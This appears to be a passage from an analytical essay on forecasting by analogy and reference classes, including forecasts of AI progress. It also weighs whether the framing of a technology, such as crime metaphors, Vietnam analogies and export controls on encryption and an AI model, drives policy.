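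Later tests used a lighter version, in which experts list and rate analogies but make the final forecast themselves. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two new government schemes in an EU country, a laptop subsidy for students and free internet-safety training for parents. The forecasts of twenty experts using unaided judgement were off by 95 percent on average. Another twenty, who first listed analogies, were off by 87 percent and did worse than the unaided group on two of the five questions. They recalled only about one analogy each on average. Five experts who met over dinner and pooled their analogies were off by only 43 percent, but they were a single group of highly experienced people.

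In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked MBA students how many of a disguised space mission's objectives would succeed. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The students were right 23 percent of the time unaided and 27 percent after listing analogies, a difference of about two students. Groups were right 57 percent of the time, but their members had already answered the same question, and they had laptops and internet access. Green and Armstrong had found that experts who discussed a conflict with colleagues did no better than those who worked alone.

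### What similar projects cost

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Somebody then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

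Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called a forecast built from a project's own details the inside view, and one built from the results of similar projects the outside view. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a routine called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its three steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in that distribution.

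In 2004 consultants tried this on plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for things going wrong, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants instead used the British transport department's figures on cost overruns on past rail projects. The table also includes the figures for roads.

| The tram counts as | Budget with a 50% chance of being enough | Budget with an 80% chance |
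|---|---|---|
| rail | £357 million (+40%) | £400 million (+57%) |
| a road | £293 million (+15%) | £337 million (+32%) |

The promoter's £320 million would have been a sensible budget for a road.

According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Edinburgh's planners compared the tram with roads when they argued in 2005 that it belonged under "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from three road projects. The suggested increase for that category was 44 percent of the estimated cost, which the planners cut to 24 percent because they believed they were managing the risks well. By 2007 they had cut it to 15 percent, which they thought was 90 percent certain to be enough. Based on the rail figures, they needed to add 68 percent for that level of certainty. The tram's cost overran by 52 percent after adjusting for inflation.

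One tram project cannot prove that the method works, and Flyvbjerg himself had compiled the figures that the planners ignored. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the method's users, and quotes Kahneman in 2011 calling it "the single most important piece of advice" for more accurate forecasting. But Flyvbjerg's own 2006 article contains almost the same sentence, so Kahneman's endorsement is not quite as independent as it seems. Experiments offer some separate support. In a 1994 study that Green and Armstrong describe, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them, and those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their estimate.

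### Starting from the base rate

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock later scored experts' forecasts. In a 1999 paper, 20 experts did no better than chance at predicting the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts.

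Starting in 2011, Tetlock and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies and called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Superforecasters typically start with a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases, and then adjust it. For example, to estimate whether a particular family has a pet, a superforecaster first looks up how many American households have one (about 62 percent at the time) and then considers the children's ages or the size of the house.

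Volunteers whom Tetlock's team trained for less than an hour were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones over four years. The training covered base rates and other advice, such as averaging several estimates, so the result shows that good habits can be taught but not how much the base rates contributed. Most of the tournament's questions were also about events within a year or so, and many concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections, for which forecasters can count past cases.

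### Reference class tennis

Edinburgh's planners had official figures for rail and still chose roads as their reference class. Writers on internet forums call this kind of contest reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits it better. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly compares it to electricity, while someone who expects an upheaval compares it to the Industrial Revolution or the appearance of human beings, and both can cite real history. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and here each side also has a motive for its choice.

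Flyvbjerg distinguishes forecasters who are honestly too optimistic from those who deliberately keep estimates low to win funding. Reference classes help the first group, but the second group needs an outside reviewer and a penalty for bad forecasts. Fixing the classes in advance also helps, as the transport department did, although the Edinburgh case shows that planners can still argue successfully for a different class.

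Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once urged people to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he argues that they should stop using the phrase because it had come to cover too many different things. He cites someone's claim that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an "AGI takeoff" (a rapid rise in ability once AI matches people at most mental work). Kokotajlo calls this exactly backwards, because an outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to count. He suggests more exact terms, including "reference class forecasting", "analogy", "trend extrapolation" and "deference".

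Some readers disagreed with the remedy. One found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful and thought other people's misuse was a poor reason to drop it. Another thought banning a word was a linguistic answer to a disagreement about method, and suggested telling people that they give outside views too much weight. Kokotajlo's list is still helpful in an argument because each item on it needs a different check. Someone who extrapolates a trend should say which years it covers, someone who defers to experts should say how good the experts' record is, and someone who offers an analogy should explain why the same cause would operate in the new case.

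### Scored forecasts about AI

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who use historical analogies carefully make better forecasts about AI. The published scores compare forecasters, not methods, so they are only indirect evidence. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI, scored his own forecasts along with other people's.

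| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median in a survey that Epoch AI scored) | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 62% (same survey) | 82% |
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
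| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd does not report how the superforecasters reasoned, so we can't tell whether their use of base rates caused the error. He does explain his own mistake. In early 2025 progress had recently sped up, and he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to its older rate. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast.

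In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster moves a guess towards the average of past cases. This would have improved the forecast for the Edinburgh tram, because there was no reason to think that project was an exception. With AI, the forecaster had to decide whether the years before 2024 still belonged in the reference class, and could not tell from the past scores.

Language models also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. But in the last row of the table, people who reasoned from history did better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did, and so far it has. The same comparison would have been a poor guide to how quickly AI would learn mathematics.

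Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as forecast, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, though it relied mostly on extrapolating recent trends and a theory of how AI would speed up its own development, and little on comparisons with older technologies.

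Many forecasters are also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions such as how well AI would do in a programming contest, and had them give ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. A reference class can help even when its average is off, because the spread of its outcomes suggests how wide a range should be.

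### Which questions the evidence covers

Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise collecting at least 20 to 30 past projects, and the rail reference class had 46. A forecaster studying how general-purpose technologies spread has perhaps half a dozen precedents, most from before anyone kept good statistics. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable class is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Green and Armstrong got their best results from experts with direct experience of the closest case, but nobody has direct experience of electrification.

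Structured analogies should be more useful for predicting what people will do about a technology. The conflicts in the experiment were about whether somebody would strike, settle or back down, and disputes over technology policy are often about the same thing. In June 2026, for example, a forecaster could have asked whether the US Commerce Department would keep its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. An expert on export law might have listed the encryption rules, the 2015 draft rule on hacking tools and the 2025 controls on model weights. The government had abandoned or stopped enforcing most of each, so the method would have forecast a retreat, and the government did retreat after 18 days.

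That list is easy to write with hindsight, and another expert might have put the blacklisting of the spyware company NSO at the top. NSO was still blacklisted that June, more than four years after the department's decision. The method requires both experts to list their cases and say how similar they are, but they still have to decide whether Anthropic was more like an American software exporter or a company the government had chosen to punish.

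## Does the framing that wins decide the policy?

The government gave way over Fable 5 in 2026, as it had over encryption in 2000, but that does not show that comparing the two cases affected the decision. The three main accounts of how a framing and a policy are connected make different predictions.

A town council might compare electric scooters with mopeds and then require riders to have a licence. Perhaps the comparison caused the rule. Thinking of mopeds may have made the councillors think about motors and injuries, and they might have let people ride without a licence if somebody had mentioned bicycles first. If so, the framing should change before the policy does, and the same people with the same interests should decide differently when they hear a different comparison.

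Or perhaps the councillors already wanted fewer scooters because shopkeepers had complained about blocked doorways, and the comparison to mopeds was a convenient justification. Without it, they would have found another. If so, policy should change when interests change or when facts such as the injury figures do, and the framing should change afterwards or not at all.

Or the comparison may have mattered because it settled who would decide. The town can make rules for bicycles, but the national transport ministry regulates motor vehicles, and it has its own staff, habits and lobbyists. If this explanation is right, we would expect policy to change when a different body takes over, and to resemble that body's usual policies.

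The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this last account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They call the common understanding of an issue its policy image, and any institution with authority to decide the issue a venue. In American nuclear power, one of their main cases, most politicians and journalists of the 1950s presented the technology as cheap, clean progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission and one friendly committee of Congress made nearly all the decisions. From the late 1960s opponents drew attention to accidents and waste, and they took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees, which had no stake in promoting reactors. Hearings there produced more bad publicity, which drew in more critics and venues. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

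Baumgartner and Jones measured the image of nuclear power separately from the policy, by counting favourable and unfavourable titles of magazine articles over several decades, which is more than most writers on framing do. Even so, other causes are hard to exclude. In the 1970s demand for electricity grew more slowly and reactors became much more expensive to build, so utilities had good reasons to stop ordering them regardless of press coverage.

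### Crime as a beast or a virus

In an experiment, unlike in history, researchers can change the framing and keep everything else the same. The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were identical in both versions.

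The researchers had already asked 28 other people what to do about a real beast or virus in a city. People wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. So the beast metaphor should lead people towards enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and the virus metaphor towards reform, such as better schools and less poverty. The table gives the share of people who chose enforcement in each of the five experiments. In the last two, people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

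| How people met the metaphor | People counted | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vivid phrases through the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then chose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then chose what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

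Thinking about the word "beast" had no effect on its own, and neither did putting the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. In the first experiment, only 3 percent of people named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and nearly everyone else pointed to the figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also reported that the difference in opinion between the two metaphor groups was larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

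*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) addressed two gaps in this design. The earlier study had no neutral group, because the only people who read the report without either metaphor had first been asked for a synonym of "beast" or "virus". It was therefore unclear whether the beast metaphor increased support for policing or the virus metaphor reduced it. The rest of the report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which fit either metaphor and might have reinforced it. The 2014 study added a neutral version, which called crime a problem, and versions without the supporting phrases.

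The researchers ran one experiment in Dutch and three in English. Each person ranked five policies and got a score from 0 to 2 for how many of their top two were about enforcement. The first three experiments, with about 250 people each, would probably have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people. The average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem, and none of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor.

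In the two experiments that asked people's views beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading the report, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggested that simply reading about crime has this effect. That is plausible, but the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities, while the one after it was about a single city where crime was rising fast.

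Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programs, had changed. People rated these programs as closer to enforcement in 2011, but a new group of 242 people rated them as closer to reform in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the policy to the reform category and counted only each person's first choice. They also left out the neutral and rewritten versions, which reduced the fourth experiment to 350 people. The expected effect then appeared, at about 5 percentage points. Under the old classification, the same data combined with a new experiment of their own had seemed to show that the virus metaphor made people *more* inclined to enforcement.

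A result that reverses when one answer moves to another column is not very secure, even though they had a good reason for moving it. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it offered 521 people only two clear options, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of those who read about a beast and 53.4 percent of those who read about a virus. If the metaphor made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Among Republicans, 70.7 percent chose patrols, compared with 48.8 percent of Democrats. The metaphor therefore mattered about a third as much as party, much less than the 2011 paper had suggested. The effect is probably real but small, and it comes from a city that nobody had heard of or had any stake in.

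### What larger collections of experiments find

Researchers have since pooled 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, with nearly 35,000 participants, that compared metaphorical and non-metaphorical framings of political issues. The pool includes the four experiments by Steen and colleagues but not the original crime study, which did not compare its metaphors with a neutral version. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor implied. If half an audience already favoured a policy, a shift that size would raise support to about 54 percent.

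The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. Changing only a few metaphorical words had an effect of 0.04, or less than 2 percentage points by the same measure. The effect was 0.22 when researchers reorganised a whole text around a comparison, for example by covering an election as a contest over who is ahead. Part of that larger effect may come from the different information such texts usually contain. Metaphors changed people's beliefs more than their policy preferences, and had no clear effect on what they intended to do. Effects were larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations and conference papers (0.05), which suggests that some weak results were not published in journals.

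Metaphor is only one way to frame an issue, and *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people heard competing frames.

### When people hear both frames

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on competing framings, including one about a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had a separate group rate the strength of the arguments. The group rated protecting open space as a strong argument for the limit, and the limit's economic cost as a strong argument against it. They rated the claim that compact towns build a sense of community as a weak argument in favour.

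People who heard a single strong argument moved towards it, while those who heard strong arguments from both sides ended up close to the people who had heard none. When people heard a strong argument and an opposing weak one, the strong one had more influence, and the weak one sometimes drove people away from the side it was meant to help. Repeating a weak argument did not make up for its weakness. In a later study, Chong and Druckman presented the opposing arguments days or weeks apart, and many people followed the most recent one.

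A survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration gave a similar reason to doubt that frames change people's minds. According to the research summary *Framing Effects*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested frames and party cues on voters, who moved closer to the party they already supported whichever side the messages took.

A framing does not always face competition, however. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied ballot campaigns on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, and found that voters often hear mainly one side because the other has less money or a weaker organisation. In the disputes over encryption and Fable, by contrast, organised opponents answered each framing the government offered, in Fable's case within days. Early in a technology's life, a single comparison may go unchallenged until opponents organise. The crime experiments are closer to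 that situation, and their effects were still modest.

### How people describe AI and what rules they want

Stone argues that public opinion on AI policy is "especially vulnerable" to strategic framing because the subject is complex. To test this, a researcher could describe the same AI model to some people as a weapon and to others as a utility or a publication, then ask everyone whether its developer should need a licence. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

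*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before and after they read briefing packets that described an AI system in either human or plain terms. Another group read articles about large-scale disasters caused by AI, to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. Without such a check, a researcher who finds no effect cannot tell whether the wording has no influence or the questionnaire is too crude to detect a change. But the study's comparison differs from the choice officials usually face, which is between one body of law and another.

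*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries that varied the proposed regulation, not the description of AI. People rated hypothetical policies whose features differed at random, and researchers used the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. People who considered AI very risky supported regulation more, as did people who knew more about AI, while trust in technology companies made no significant difference. If most people already want AI regulated, a new framing has little room to change that. It could still affect which rules they prefer, or how much they would give up for them.

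People's experience with AI may also shape how they frame it. In the survey study *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who expected AI to make life easier were much more likely to see it as an opportunity. Support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current EU regulation was adequate. Because the answers were collected at one time, they can't prove which belief came first, but they are consistent with people using a tool, liking it and then describing it favourably.

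In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 types. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The types, together with how human, warm and competent the answers made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the differences in trust. The study did not measure support for regulation. Trust may also have shaped the comparisons, since an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may well have distrusted AI before calling it a thief.

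### Korea, Dien Bien Phu and Munich

Officials, unlike people in an experiment, spend months on a decision, know the subject and hear from colleagues who disagree. Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam decisions of 1965 is the best-known attempt to show that analogies influence them even so. It draws on declassified memos and minutes and on interviews with former officials.

President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam most often to the Korean War. American troops had stopped a communist attack from the north in 1950, so the advisers inferred that they could do the same in South Vietnam. China had entered that war when American forces approached its border, so they also inferred that too violent an attack on North Vietnam might bring China in again. Khong argues that this second lesson explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing over a fast, heavy campaign, and why he sent large numbers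 of troops without calling up the reserves. The general aim of containing communism would have been equally consistent with the harsher options.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, instead compared the war to France's in Vietnam, which France lost after its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In an October 1964 memo, Ball explained how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, which had fought with United Nations backing and a stable government. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo explaining how the United States differed from France. Both men roughly followed Paul Bartha's test by looking for differences that would undermine the other's argument. Neither changed his mind, and Johnson followed the advisers who compared Vietnam to Korea.

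Critics of this kind of explanation point out that supporters of escalation chose the encouraging precedent and its main opponent the discouraging one, as they would have if they had made up their minds first. Khong answers that officials used the analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade, and kept to them when colleagues pointed out the flaws. Two officials' careers support this. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began, and Ball had worked with the French government as a lawyer during its war in Indochina, so each had his analogy long before 1965. But the same experience could have formed each man's whole view of wars in Asia, and the analogy could have been a convenient summary of that view.

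The argument about the form of the escalation is harder to dismiss, though that form has other possible explanations too. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, so an official could fear Chinese intervention without thinking of Korea. Johnson also had a large domestic program before Congress, and calling up the reserves would have started a public argument about the war.

In a 1995 article on Congress's January 1991 debate over whether to authorise war against Iraq, Andrew Taylor and John Rourke instead concluded that members had mostly chosen analogies to suit positions they already held. Supporters of war recalled Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and opponents recalled Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke found that members' party and ideology largely predicted their positions.

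The two findings are compatible because they concern people with different jobs. A member of Congress votes yes or no on a finished text and then explains the vote to the public. An adviser has to invent options and guess how an enemy will react, and can base those guesses on a past war. If that explains the difference, analogies should affect a policy's details more than its direction. Checking this for technology policy would take private records like the ones Khong had, and those are mostly unavailable. The National Security Agency's reasoning in 1999 is still largely unknown, and the White House has withheld its records on the 2026 framework for AI models.

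### Five policy changes compared

The public record at least shows the order of events. The table lists five policy changes from the disputes over encryption, gene editing, surveillance tools and AI.

| Case | Did the framing change first? | Did policy change while the framing stayed the same? | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, 1996–2000 | Partly. Commercial encryption stopped being a munition in 1996, but most controls remained | Yes. The rules of 2000 freed products that were already on the dual-use list | Foreign competitors, an election, a bill in Congress |
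| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | No | Yes. The US advisory board treated the papers as publications throughout, and reversed its advice | Revised papers; no practical way to share redacted details |
| Edited crops in the EU, 2018–26 | Yes. The comparison with conventional breeding was common before 2018 | No. The new category was itself the new policy | Breeders and farmers who wanted the technology |
| Intrusion software, 2013–22 | Partly. Critics presented the tools as defensive before the US dropped its draft | Mostly. The tools stayed on the dual-use list while the definition and exceptions changed | Almost 300 comments, many from industry; attackers and defenders use the same techniques |
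| AI models, June 2026 | No. One letter applied the export label and imposed the licence | Yes. Commerce lifted the controls without giving up its claim to the power | Amazon's warning, a feud with the company, a new safeguard |

The idea that framing decides policy fits encryption and the bird-flu papers least well. Exporters gained little when encryption lost its munitions label. The advisory board on H5N1 changed its advice within four months, but not its view of what a scientific paper is. The Dutch government did change the framing when it called Ron Fouchier's manuscript an export, but this only added a permit requirement, and *Science* still published the paper.

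The European ruling of 2018 on gene editing is the best evidence that framing can decide policy. Against the advice of the court's own adviser, the judges applied a definition that legislators had written into law in 2001, based on a comparison with the insertion of genes. It is hard to find an interest group strong enough to explain this, as the small farmers who brought the case were hardly the most powerful lobby in European agriculture. Scientists in 2018 were comparing gene editing with breeding, but that comparison had no legal force and changed nothing until 2026, after breeders and several governments had taken it up.

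The written definition of intrusion software also had unintended effects, because it covered people who defend networks. Interests and technical facts then led to corrections in the text, but these took until 2022.

The evidence on venues is also mixed. In 1996 encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which on Baumgartner and Jones's account should have brought a friendlier policy. The Clinton administration seems to have expected this too, since it gave the Justice Department a vote and set aside the usual rule on foreign availability so that Commerce would handle encryption as State had. That is evidence that officials think venues matter, and also that a determined president can cancel their effect. In the Dutch and Fable cases, officials seem to have started with the power they needed and then chosen a label that gave it to them. Export law let them act at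 once, so they treated a manuscript and a chatbot's answers as exports.

American broadband policy shows the same order more clearly, because the record includes votes. In January 2014 a federal appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission that it could not forbid internet providers to block or discriminate against traffic while it classed them as an information service. The commission could impose those rules only by changing the category. It did so in 2015 and reversed itself in 2017 and 2024. All three votes were three to two along party lines, and both reversals came after the other party had won the presidency and then a majority on the commission. The court ruling explains the timing of the first change, and party control explains the timing of the reversals. The category still mattered, because providers had these duties only under the new one.

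The closest thing to an experiment in the record is the State Department's decision to let Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk with the same source code. The applicant, officials, law and code were the same, so the category decided the outcome, although the disk was also easier to use than the book. The category did not hold for long against other pressures, and rules issued in 2000 let programmers post such code online.

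### How much five famous cases can prove

If a historian decides which framing won by looking at which policy won, the winning framing will always match the policy, so the match can't show that the framing decided it. Measuring the framing independently, as Baumgartner and Jones did with magazine titles, avoids this problem. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for all five of these disputes, so the table's second column rests on judgement, and another reader might fill in some rows differently. Several framings were also in use at once in every case. In the same year, the NSA treated encryption as a weapon, Daniel Bernstein treated it as speech and Netscape treated it as a product.

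Five cases are too few to be good evidence of a pattern unless the framing changed before the policy in all of them, and the table does not come close to that. If framing had no influence and happened to change first half the time, it would come first in all five cases about 3 percent of the time, and in at least four about 19 percent of the time. The table also lists at least one plausible rival cause in every row, so even five out of five would leave framing as one candidate among several.

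These cases are also famous because people fought over what the technology was like. An unchallenged comparison might have the most influence where officials quietly regulated a technology using the first category that came to mind, and such a technology would not be in the table. Chong and Druckman's results give this some support, since frames moved people most when nobody countered them. The cases are also not independent, because later officials and campaigners had learned from the earlier disputes. The same organisations fought several of the cases, the Wassenaar Arrangement handled both encryption and intrusion software, and opponents of the Fable order quoted the encryption cases.

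A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The reversal on H5N1 shows that policy can change while the framing stays the same, and the 2018 ruling is evidence against the claim that categories are always an excuse for what powerful interests wanted anyway. Finding out how often either thing happens would take a larger sample of more routine cases. The State Department's rulings on whether an item belongs on the Munitions List would be a good place to start. There are hundreds of them, mostly about obscure parts and instruments. A researcher could compare how sales changed for similar products that were placed on the list or left off it. That would measure the effect of a legal category but reveal little about public framing, because hardly anyone outside the trade has argued about what those products are like.
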